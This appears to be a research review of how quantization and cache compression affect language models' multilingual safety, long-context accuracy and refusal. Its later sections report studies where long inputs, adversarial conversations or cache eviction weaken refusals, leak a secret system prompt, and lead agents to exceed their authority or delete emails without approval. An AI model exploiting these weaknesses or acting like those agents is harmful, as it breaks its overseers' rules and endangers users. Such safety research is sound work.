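| Qwen, English | 87.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |

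At four bits, quantized models lost more safe replies in Korean and Arabic than in English, on average. Across the six AWQ and GPTQ builds, the average share of safe replies fell by 0.9 percentage points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. Every four-bit build gave fewer safe replies in both Korean and Arabic, while half gave slightly more in English. At eight bits, the average losses were 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic.

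Qwen gives the fairest comparison because it started with similar rates of safe replies in all three languages. Its GPTQ build lost about a ninth of its safe replies in Arabic and about a thousandth in English, a large difference whether measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. Llama's GPTQ build lost more than half of its safe replies in both Korean and Arabic, compared with about a twentieth in English.

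Some of these figures vary much more between runs than others. In Korean, the 16-bit Llama's safe rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the three runs, nearly as large as the 8.4-point loss under GPTQ. Llama's Arabic result is more reliable, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the original and 3.6 for the GPTQ build. Qwen's Korean and Arabic losses under GPTQ are also much larger than the variation between runs. Qwen's eight-bit builds lost at most 2.2 points in any language.

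### Where the lost safe replies went

A quantized model may replace a safe reply with harmful help or with one that makes no sense. The next table shows both outcomes under GPTQ, the method with the largest losses. The last column shows the share of valid replies that were unsafe.

| Model and language | Unsafe (%) | Invalid (%) | Unsafe share of intelligible replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 6.9 → 6.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 6.9 → 6.2 |
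| Gemma, Korean | 40.8 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.1 | 44.5 → 51.5 |
| Gemma, Arabic | 30.3 → 28.9 | 12.4 → 14.9 | 34.6 → 34.1 |
| Llama, English | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 | 16.1 → 19.6 |
| Llama, Korean | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 74.9 |
| Llama, Arabic | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 | 40.2 → 49.8 |
| Qwen, English | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 12.5 → 12.7 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 | 11.4 → 15.5 |
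| Qwen, Arabic | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 | 12.2 → 16.6 |

Whether GPTQ made Llama less safe in Arabic depends on the measure. Out of 315 prompts, the original model gave roughly 100 safe replies, 67 unsafe ones and 145 invalid ones, while the GPTQ build gave about 48, 48 and 217. Judged by safe replies, which fell by half, the build seems much less safe. But it was also less likely to give a harmful answer to a harmful request in Arabic, because it failed to answer more often.

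Among the replies that made sense, the unsafe share rose from 40% to 50%. This figure matters more for a persistent user, who can resend a request until the reply is readable. But it is weak evidence that the model began answering harmful requests it had previously refused. The share would have risen by the same amount if about 52 of the safe replies and 19 of the unsafe ones had turned into nonsense and no refusal had become a harmful answer. The published totals don't show how individual replies changed.

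Under AWQ, the same model's unsafe replies in Arabic fell from 21.4% to 11.1% of all replies, and from 40% to 31% of intelligible replies. The AWQ build was safer than the original by both measures, even though its share of safe replies fell by 7.2 percentage points. The drop in safe replies is better described as a loss of ability in Arabic than as a decline in safety, which is how Al Hakim and colleagues count it.

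Qwen's decline looks more like a loss of safety. Its GPTQ build's safe replies fell by 9.1 points in Arabic, with about 6 points becoming invalid and 3 unsafe. In Korean, they fell by 6.8 points, split almost evenly between invalid and unsafe replies. The model still wrote intelligible replies to nearly nine in ten prompts in both languages, so incoherence can't obscure much of the change in safety. Unsafe replies rose by about 10 prompts in each language, roughly twice the largest change in any of Qwen's eight-bit builds.

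A rise of 10 prompts is small. If a tenth of the 315 labels changed at random, about the share that changed in one of Kaya's eight-bit builds, the net change would typically be five or six prompts. Qwen's increase is larger than that, is based on three runs and appears in both languages, so it is probably real. The largest rise in harmful replies was for Gemma in Korean, at 5.7 points under GPTQ and 4.1 under AWQ. Gemma's harmful replies in Arabic hardly changed.

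Across all six four-bit builds, safe Korean replies fell by an average of 5.7 points, while unsafe replies rose by 0.7 and invalid ones by 5.1. In Arabic, unsafe replies fell by 2.0 points and invalid ones rose by 8.5. In English, unsafe replies rose by 0.5 points. On average, then, quantization damaged these models' ability to answer in Korean and Arabic much more than it increased the harmful help they gave. Without Llama, which lowered the averages for unsafe replies, those replies rose by 3.5 points in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic.

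### Is it the language, the method or the test?

This pattern fits Marchisio and colleagues' finding that quantization harms general ability more in languages with non-Latin scripts. Calibration probably contributes. Al Hakim and colleagues kept the calibration data from the original GPTQ and AWQ papers, which is mostly English. GPTQ depends more on the calibration language than AWQ does, and it lost more safe replies in all six comparisons in Korean and Arabic. A GPTQ model calibrated on several languages might have lost fewer, but they didn't make one.

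The study has no direct test of ability in Korean or Arabic. Its general helpfulness test, AlpacaEval, is in English, and Qwen's GPTQ build did as well on it as the original. Multiple-choice questions from the bias benchmark MBBQ are a partial substitute in other languages. Under GPTQ, Qwen's accuracy on them fell by 3.4 points in English, 5.6 in Spanish, 3.7 in Dutch and 3.9 in Turkish. Of these four languages, the safety test includes only English, so the rise in invalid replies is the only evidence of how much ability the builds lost in Korean and Arabic.

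Llama's GPTQ build may also have been unusually damaged. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in English, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while no other usable build lost more than about 2 points. However, its AlpacaEval score fell by only 1 point. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of a smaller Qwen model because it failed so badly. Llama's 16.5-point loss in Arabic, the largest in the study, may therefore be due as much to a bad build as to the language.

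The absolute rates depend heavily on the test set-up. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of MultiJail's English prompts and to an average of 4.1% in Arabic, Korean and Thai. Al Hakim and colleagues recorded 16.0% in English, 21.4% in Arabic and 26.3% in Korean for the same model and prompts. The two studies used different judges, and one of these, Gemini, was instructed to count any direct answer to a harmful request as unsafe, whatever it contained. A judge's bias matters less when comparing a quantized model with its original, provided that the judge treats both alike. That is uncertain here, because quantization produced more half-garbled Arabic replies, which are harder to label than fluent ones.

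Bias tests in the same study don't show that quantization consistently does more harm in other languages than in English. Excluding the broken Gemma build, MBBQ's bias scores barely changed in any of its four languages. The largest change was in Turkish, where the score for an eight-bit build of Qwen rose from 0.001 to 0.015. The four-bit builds of that model changed less. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the likelihood of more and less stereotypical sentences, quantization changed English scores more than French ones.

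### Lower precision and low-resource languages

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of refusal across languages in models quantized below four bits, or one that tests quantized models in low-resource languages. This is partly because so little safety research covers non-English languages. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even high-resource languages other than English received minimal attention.

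Thomas found that perplexity in Arabic rose about fourfold in one small model at three bits, so invalid replies would probably become much more common in Arabic at that precision. Harmful replies could become more common if a model can still answer in Arabic but refuses less often, or less common if it can no longer write Arabic, which would also make it useless for harmless purposes. The four-bit results for Qwen and Llama already show mild versions of both outcomes.

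An undergraduate researcher in Mumbai has proposed an experiment to separate loss of refusal from loss of language ability, and is seeking between $500 and $1,200 for it on the funding site Manifund. The researcher plans to run Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits and in four-bit NF4, in ten languages. MultiJail would measure refusal, and Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, would measure ability in the same languages. Comparing the scores would show whether refusal in a language falls further than the loss of ability would explain. The researcher also plans to check whether quantized models stop recognizing harmful content, or still recognize it but fail to refuse. The software is working, but there are no results yet.

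This would be the most direct test so far, although the design has some gaps. NF4, unlike GPTQ, needs no calibration data, so finding no effect with NF4 wouldn't rule out one with GPTQ, which caused the largest losses in Korean and Arabic. A model can also answer a reading test correctly and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph, so the experiment would need an "invalid" label as well as the reading scores. Llama-3.1-8B refuses so few harmful requests in some low-resource languages that even a complete loss of refusal would be a small drop in percentage points.

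## Do quantized models lose more ability as the input grows longer?

Models quantized to eight bits keep nearly all their ability on long inputs, in one case up to a million tokens. At four bits and below, they often lose more accuracy as the input grows, though some models and methods lose almost none at any length. Unquantized models also find long inputs harder, which explains part of the pattern.

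### Finding a needle in 128,000 tokens

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic evaluation of quantized models on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens. It covered Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. Mekala and colleagues compared each 16-bit original with two eight-bit versions (FP8 and GPTQ) and three four-bit versions (AWQ, GPTQ and NF4) on about 9,700 test examples.

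Most of the examples hide a sentence (the "needle"), such as "The number for the green bicycle is 48213", in a long, unrelated text and ask the model for the number. Harder versions add similar sentences about other objects, give several numbers for one object, or replace the number with a 32-character string. The benchmark RULER supplied 900 examples in English, and ONERULER supplied 7,800 in 26 languages. In half of the ONERULER examples, every needle is a decoy, so the correct answer is that the text doesn't contain the number. Both benchmarks use texts of about 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens (8K, 64K and 128K).

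Averaged over all tasks, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point at eight bits. At four bits, it fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. The four-bit losses were larger on long inputs, averaging 23 points at 128K tokens with the worst method. On RULER at 8K tokens, every quantized model scored about as well as its original.

The eight-bit result depended on a fix to one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The standard GPTQ recipe noticeably reduced its accuracy, so Mekala and colleagues made their own build with SmoothQuant added, which restored the accuracy.

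Quantization had less effect on NoCha, which asks models to judge pairs of true and false claims about whole novels. But the models judged only about 30% of the pairs correctly before quantization, and guessing would give 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

### Harder inputs or more damage?

Full-precision models also do worse on long inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens and found a median drop of 10.4 points. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found large drops even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

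A rounding error of a given size is more likely to change a model's answer when the model only just finds the right answer in a long text. Losses in percentage points could therefore grow with length even if rounding did no more damage to the model's computations than it does on short texts. One way to adjust for this is to measure accuracy in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 98% is as large as a fall from 60% to 43%, about 0.7.

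Mekala and colleagues' statistical models give these losses in log-odds for the four-bit builds:

| Benchmark and method | 8K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, AWQ | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| RULER, GPTQ | 1.51 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| RULER, NF4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| ONERULER, AWQ | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ONERULER, GPTQ | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| ONERULER, NF4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

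On ONERULER, all three methods did more damage at 64K and 128K than at 8K, so the greater difficulty of long inputs doesn't explain the whole increase. Only AWQ's loss kept growing between 64K and 128K. RULER shows no consistent increase with length, but its 8K figures are imprecise because the models made so few errors at that length.

The loss in percentage points still matters more to users. A fall from 60% to 43% means 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with one more for a fall from 99% to 98%.

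### Differences between models

Under NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on ONERULER's two longer lengths, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. The two ONERULER tasks count equally, so failing one completely could lower the score by at most 50 points. Llama-3.1-70B must therefore have become worse both at finding needles and at recognizing when the right one was missing.

A method's results on one benchmark were also a poor predictor of its results on another. NF4 was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B on ONERULER, but the same model lost 30.7 points on RULER when quantized with NF4. Larger models usually lost less, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 10.3 points on RULER under four-bit GPTQ.

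### Length and language together

On ONERULER's longer texts, the four-bit models lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. None of these losses was statistically significant, but only one in 26 examples was in English, so the test could easily have missed a real loss. In other high-resource languages, the models lost 3.8 points under GPTQ and 14 under NF4. In the four low-resource languages (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil), they lost 4.7 points under AWQ and 8.4 under NF4.

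The gap between English and other languages is clear only under NF4. Pooled over all three input lengths, NF4 lowered the log-odds by 0.27 in English, 0.38 in low-resource languages and 0.76 in other high-resource languages. AWQ and GPTQ lowered them about as much in English as in other languages.

Much of the NF4 gap probably comes from Llama-3.1-70B, whose 59-point loss adds nearly 12 points to the five-model average loss. That model must have lost far less in English, unless the other four improved greatly. Script had no consistent effect, unlike in Marchisio and colleagues' tests. GPTQ did slightly more damage in languages with non-Latin scripts, and NF4 did more in Latin-script ones.

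These results show that quantized models can lose more ability in other languages than in English when inputs are long. Mekala and colleagues don't report how this gap differs between 8K and 128K, so we can't tell whether it widens with length.

### Rounding errors in token positions

Mekala and colleagues suggest that quantized models may lose more ability on long inputs because rounding errors build up in the encoding of token positions, but they did not test this.

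Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, the model compares a list of numbers from the first token, its query, with a list from the second, its key. RoPE first rotates pairs of numbers in each list by angles that depend on the token's position:

angle = p × b^(−2i/d)

Here p is the token's position, i is the number of the pair, d is the length of the list and b is a constant, 10,000 in Llama-2. Because RoPE rotates both lists this way, their comparison should depend only on the distance between the tokens, so moving the whole text along by 16 positions should not change the result.

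Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found that this holds for Llama-2-7B at 32 bits but not in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format. The discrepancy came mostly from the first token and grew as the text lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Mekala and colleagues cite this paper for their explanation. But their original models also ran in bfloat16 and should have had the same error, so that error alone can't explain why the four-bit builds did worse.

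Four-bit weights could still make position errors worse. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, tested this with Llama-2-7B, which normally reads up to 4,096 tokens. They extended its range with YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations so that distant positions resemble those seen in training. With an eightfold extension, AWQ raised perplexity by 1.6% at 16K tokens. With a 32-fold extension, the increase was 28% at 32K and 62% at 131K. The jump between 16K and 32K is partly due to the larger extension, but the rise from 28% to 62% occurred with the extension unchanged.

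Qiao and colleagues then rescaled the weights that produce queries and keys, using a different factor for each band of rotation speeds. At 131K, the rescaled four-bit model closed about a quarter of the gap between AWQ and the original. This is good evidence that rounding and position encoding interact in a model extended far beyond its training length.

Context extension is a less convincing explanation for Mekala and colleagues' results. They used YaRN to extend the Qwen models beyond 32K tokens, but Llama-3.1 needed no extension. Yet Llama-3.1-70B had the largest loss, and Qwen2.5-72B lost nothing under the same quantization method.

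### Memory for long inputs

Mekala and colleagues quantized only the weights in their four-bit models. Someone working with long documents may also want to quantize the KV cache, which stores each token's keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Unlike the weights, the cache takes up more memory as the input grows.

In each of its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes:

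(1,024 + 1,024) × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

| Cache precision | 8K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 GiB | 16 GiB |
| 8 bits | 0.5 GiB | 8 GiB |
| 4 bits | 0.25 GiB | 4 GiB |

These figures leave out the small amount of extra memory needed to store scales. At 128K tokens, the 16-bit cache is larger than the model's 16-bit weights (14.96 GiB) and about three and a half times the size of its Q4_K_M file (4.58 GiB). Quantizing only the weights would therefore leave most of the memory use in place.

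Large data-centre models have the same problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model needs eight GPUs to process a million tokens at 16 bits but four with FP8 or NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit floating-point format.

### Why cache errors could matter more

A token's share of attention depends on its score relative to the scores of all the others. If the needle's score is s and the other n tokens each score zero, its share is

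e^s / (e^s + n)

Suppose s is 12. The needle gets 95% of the attention among 8,000 other tokens and 56% among 128,000. If a rounding error in its key lowers s to 11, its share falls by 7 percentage points in the short text, to 88%, and by 24 in the long one, to 32%. Real scores vary much more than this, and errors in the weights can shift them too, but the example shows how an error of the same size could do more damage in a longer input.

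*D-Quant* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of storing the cache at about 2.3 bits per number. The table shows how many points each method lost on RULER compared with a 16-bit cache.

| Model and cache method | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, KIVI | 10.4 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, OScaR | 5.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, D-Quant | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
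| Llama-3.1-8B, KIVI | 8.5 | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OScaR | 1.7 | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, D-Quant | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

KIVI and OScaR lose more ability as the input grows, while D-Quant, Su and colleagues' own method, loses almost none. D-Quant gives common values shorter codes, so it can fit a finer grid in the same space. Even at this precision, then, long inputs don't have to cause large losses.

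Again, KIVI's loss grows partly because long inputs are harder. In log-odds, the loss rises from about 1.2 at 4K to 1.6 at 128K in Qwen3-8B, but stays at about 1.1 to 1.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B also needed YaRN at 64K and above, which may have added to its losses.

The type of task can matter more than the length. *KVLinC* (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B with a KIVI cache of about 2.5 bits. At 8K tokens, the model still found a single simple needle 99.4% of the time, but quantization lowered its accuracy on the hardest test with many similar needles from 96.0% to 5.6%. Even at 4K tokens, quantization lowered accuracy on that test from 98.4% to 20.2%.

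### Newer models and formats

How much accuracy a four-bit cache loses depends heavily on the method. In *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), a plain four-bit cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a reading test from 73% to 43% at 4K tokens and from 60% to 16% at 8K. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports losses of under 1% with an NVFP4 cache, including on RULER at 64K. NVIDIA sells the hardware for this format, so an independent test would be more convincing.

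In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested another method of quantizing the cache on larger models. Qwen3-30B's average retrieval score on inputs of up to 256K tokens fell from 45.8% to 42.3% with a four-bit cache and to 31.2% with a three-bit one. Most of the three-bit loss came at 128K and 256K. In Llama-3.3-70B, the three-bit variants lost up to 8 points at 64K. At 128K, the original model scored below 10%, too low for a useful comparison.

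Eight-bit caches usually lose little accuracy on long inputs. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, found that Qwen3.5-27B kept its average retrieval score on inputs of up to a million tokens. But they also found that in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, switching to FP8 on one generation of Nvidia GPUs cut needle accuracy at 128K tokens from 91% to 13%. The GPUs were adding up values from more than 100,000 tokens with too little precision. More precise addition brought accuracy back to 89% with an eight-bit cache. At least some failures on long inputs therefore come from the software's arithmetic, not from the number of bits stored.

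There is less evidence about four-bit floating-point weights on long inputs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports almost no loss on three short benchmarks when a 375-billion-parameter model used NVFP4 weights with eight-bit activations, and a 0.74-point loss with four-bit activations. The model's developers warn that these short tests don't establish accuracy at the full input length.

### Long answers

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, so they may face similar problems even when the question is short. Kurtić and colleagues found that a three-bit cache lowered scores on hard mathematics and coding tests by about 20 points in a Qwen3-30B reasoning model, and by up to 8 points in MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion parameters. A four-bit cache preserved about 96% of the Qwen model's accuracy.

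Quantization can also make reasoning longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that four-bit AWQ and GPTQ weights largely preserved accuracy and length, while three-bit weights lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning. Across 28 pairs of model and method, larger accuracy losses tended to come with longer outputs. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found extra steps and repetition at four and three bits, even when the final answers were still correct.

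Some newer models replace much of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates after each token. *STEPQuant* (2026) found that storing this state at a uniform four bits made a Kimi model fail almost all the competition mathematics problems it was given. Its answers averaged 63,400 tokens, close to the limit of 65,536. Allocating precision more selectively preserved accuracy and kept answers near their normal length.

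Retraining quantized models helps less with long answers than with short ones. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) rounded three small Qwen3 models to 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, which reduced their accuracy on five mathematics and coding tests to zero. For all six resulting models, training to imitate the originals restored much of the ability to give short answers but less of the ability to write long ones. The tasks with longer answers may also have been harder, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

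## Do long inputs weaken refusal, and does quantization add to it?

Many models give more unsafe replies on long inputs than on short ones, but the size of the change varies widely, and some models refuse more often as the input grows. There is very little evidence on whether quantization makes the change larger. The one experiment that varied both KV cache precision and input length found no consistent worsening up to about 8,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have published the same test for quantized weights.

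### Harmful requests about a document

In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a long prompt containing many examples could make models less likely to refuse. Ordinary documents can have a similar effect. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 instructions meant to draw unsafe replies, both with and without web documents on the same subjects. The documents averaged 5,424 words.

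The scoring was stricter when the prompt included a document. A model had to reply safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after, whereas one safe reply was enough without a document. If the two replies were independent, this rule alone would square the safety rate, as the middle column shows.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone (%) | Same rate squared (%) | Safe, with document (%) |
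|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 58.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

The two replies probably tended to agree, so the middle column overstates the effect of the scoring. That effect could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but less than a third of it for the two small models. People often quantize small models like these, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate is already so low, at 13.4%, that quantization could not lower it much further.

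Length caused only part of the drop in safety. Lu and colleagues took 400 of the instructions and replaced each document with random words or with a document on another subject, keeping the length the same. All four models in this test were least safe with the relevant document. In a separate test, the safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and barely changed after that, while the Llama-3.1 models' rates kept falling as the text grew.

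*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* also suggests that content affects refusal more than length does. The 2026 paper lengthened harmful text supplied by a user while keeping its meaning almost unchanged. Most models, including Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, gave about as many harmful replies as before. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more, but only when the text approached their maximum input length.

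### Plainly stated requests

Newer models usually still refuse a harmful request that is stated in full within a long input. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid 100 such requests in surrounding text and ended each input with a neutral question. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe replies was 100% with no surrounding text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

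Gemini-3-flash accounts for more than half of that small decline. It fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000, while nine of the other models stayed at 98% or above. However, the measure is lenient. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if their judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request, so partial help counted as safe. The models were also much less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim because no single passage stated it.

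### Agents and long conversations

Long inputs can raise or lower refusal rates when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful and harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to roughly 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5's stayed high, while DeepSeek-V3.1's fell slightly at first, then rose as the input neared the model's limit.

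We can infer little about harm from these changes in refusal without the models' scores on harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on those tasks had fallen to zero, so it could no longer do the work. GPT-4.1-nano's score halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. They had placed the padding after the task. Performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, which is closer to a long history.

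A long conversation can also put repeated pressure on a model. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had refused at first became much more likely to comply as a hostile user continued, though the accumulated text may not have been the only cause. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tested models as agents, Claude Opus 4.6 later carried out something unsafe after 8% of its initial refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5 after 47% and Mistral Large 3 after 60%.

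Models can also stop following a prohibition they read early in a conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found the largest decline in Mistral Large 3, which obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 20% at the twenty-fifth. The model still followed instructions to do something, such as adding a status line, 100% of the time. Each status line in the conversation gives the model another example to copy, while obeying a prohibition adds no visible example.

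### Do long inputs narrow the margin?

If a long input narrows the margin by which a model favours refusal, rounding should turn more refusals into compliance. The best evidence that the margin narrows comes from safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier set-ups. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the harmful passages in inputs of about 250 words and 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words.

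Most of this loss came from diluting the harmful passage with harmless text. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Inside six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell three- to fivefold as the harmless text grew, and the margin of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank, in some cases below zero.

If a chat model's refusal margin shrank in the same way, quantization could weaken refusal more in a long input even if the rounding noise stayed the same. But nobody appears to have measured how that margin changes with input length. The effect may also be weaker when the harmful request is at the end of the input, since the model doesn't have to find it among other text.

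### Precision and length together

An appendix to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* contains the experiment that varied both cache precision and input length. It put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before each of 100 harmful requests and compared a four-bit cache with a 16-bit one at each length. With the four-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 91 to 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no steady trend as length increased, compared with 15.2% in the main test without added text.

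Qwen2.5-7B can't show whether longer inputs weaken refusal further, because it had already lost about 90% of its refusals with no added text. Only the Mistral-7B results are informative, and they rest on about 63 original refusals at each length, so the range from 1.5% to 13.8% is a difference of about eight replies. The longest inputs are also short by current standards, and on RULER, Mekala and colleagues' weight-quantized models lost accuracy mainly on inputs longer than these.

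The same paper tested the four-bit cache in multi-turn conversations designed to talk the model out of refusing. Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost none. Both figures are lower than in the single-request test, but the two tests used different prompts.

The nearest result on weight quantization comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026). In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, they put 2,048 tokens of filler before each of 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B. With the full cache, a classifier counted 99.0% of replies as refusals at 16 bits and 99.5% with four-bit weights. Four-bit weights did no visible harm at this short length, but they didn't test the four-bit model at any other length.

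### Dropping cache entries

Much of the research on KV cache compression concerns eviction, which deletes the stored keys and values of some tokens. Quantization keeps an entry for every token but stores it less precisely, so the model may still be able to use entries that eviction would have deleted.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues mainly studied cache eviction, keeping the first four entries and the last 30% of the cache. With eviction, the 16-bit model's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but the classifier found no decline. A human annotator agreed with the classifier's label on 53 of 56 disputed replies, most of which declined the request without using a standard phrase. The gap in the phrase-based rate appeared only with long filler. It was zero with no filler and 3 points with 512 tokens. Long inputs can therefore appear to weaken refusal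 when they only change its wording.

With four-bit weights, eviction lowered the refusal rate measured by the classifier from 99.5% to 97.0%. This is the only hint that quantized weights and a shortened cache might do more damage together, and the difference is five replies out of 200. On a different set of 200 requests, the 16-bit model's rate fell by 4.5 points under eviction, so the choice of requests mattered at least as much as the precision of the weights.

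Eviction does more damage when someone is trying to get around a model's safeguards. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) used a method that passes only 25% of the tokens to the model's later layers. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 30% to 63% on one set of hostile prompts and from 44% to 51% on another. Ni and Lao suggest that the method can discard the words that show a request is harmful. It can also discard the details of the user's question, and the model then gives a stock refusal.

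Some systems instead encode text into a small set of vectors. When Nguyen and Lin (2026) encoded entire harmful requests this way in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 37%. This test was deliberately severe, since such systems usually encode only the documents and leave the user's request as text. The encoder is trained to preserve meaning but not whatever triggers a refusal, and its errors may not resemble the rounding errors from quantization.

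Eviction can also remove a developer's instructions. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that included an order not to reveal its contents. As the researchers evicted more of the prompt, the models began to reveal it, partly because several methods deleted more of the secrecy order than of the other instructions. Leaks declined at very high compression because the models had lost the text they were supposed to keep secret.

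### What a missed passage implies

The rise and fall in leaks shows why worse retrieval can't simply be counted as less safety. Suppose a model finds a passage in a long input 95% of the time at full precision and 72% of the time after quantization. That 23-point drop matches the average drop for the worst four-bit method at 128,000 tokens in Mekala and colleagues' tests.

If the passage is a rule, and nothing else stops the model from doing harm, it does harm whenever it misses the rule. The rate rises from 5% to 28%. If the passage is the harmful request itself, the model has to find it and then fail to refuse:

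harmful replies = f × (1 − r)

Here f is the share of requests the model finds, and r is the share of those it refuses. If r stays at 90%, harmful replies fall from 9.5% to 7.2%. The quantized model would give more harmful replies than the original only if r fell below about 87%.

Experiments with agents confirm that losing a rule can greatly change what an agent does. When an agent's history grows too long, software often replaces it with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a chance to exceed their authority. The agents did so in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on what they could do, and in none when it kept them. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent managing an inbox was told not to delete emails without approval. It broke this rule in none of 100 sessions before its history was summarized and in 30 of 100 afterwards.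 In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Summarizing can remove a rule from the text altogether, which rounding doesn't do.

Models depend much less on such a rule to refuse plainly harmful requests, because developers train them to refuse. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed the safety instructions from Qwen2.5-3B's prompt but kept the full cache, the classifier still counted 99.5% of the model's replies as refusals. Losing an early instruction is therefore more dangerous when it is a task-specific rule, such as asking before deleting emails.

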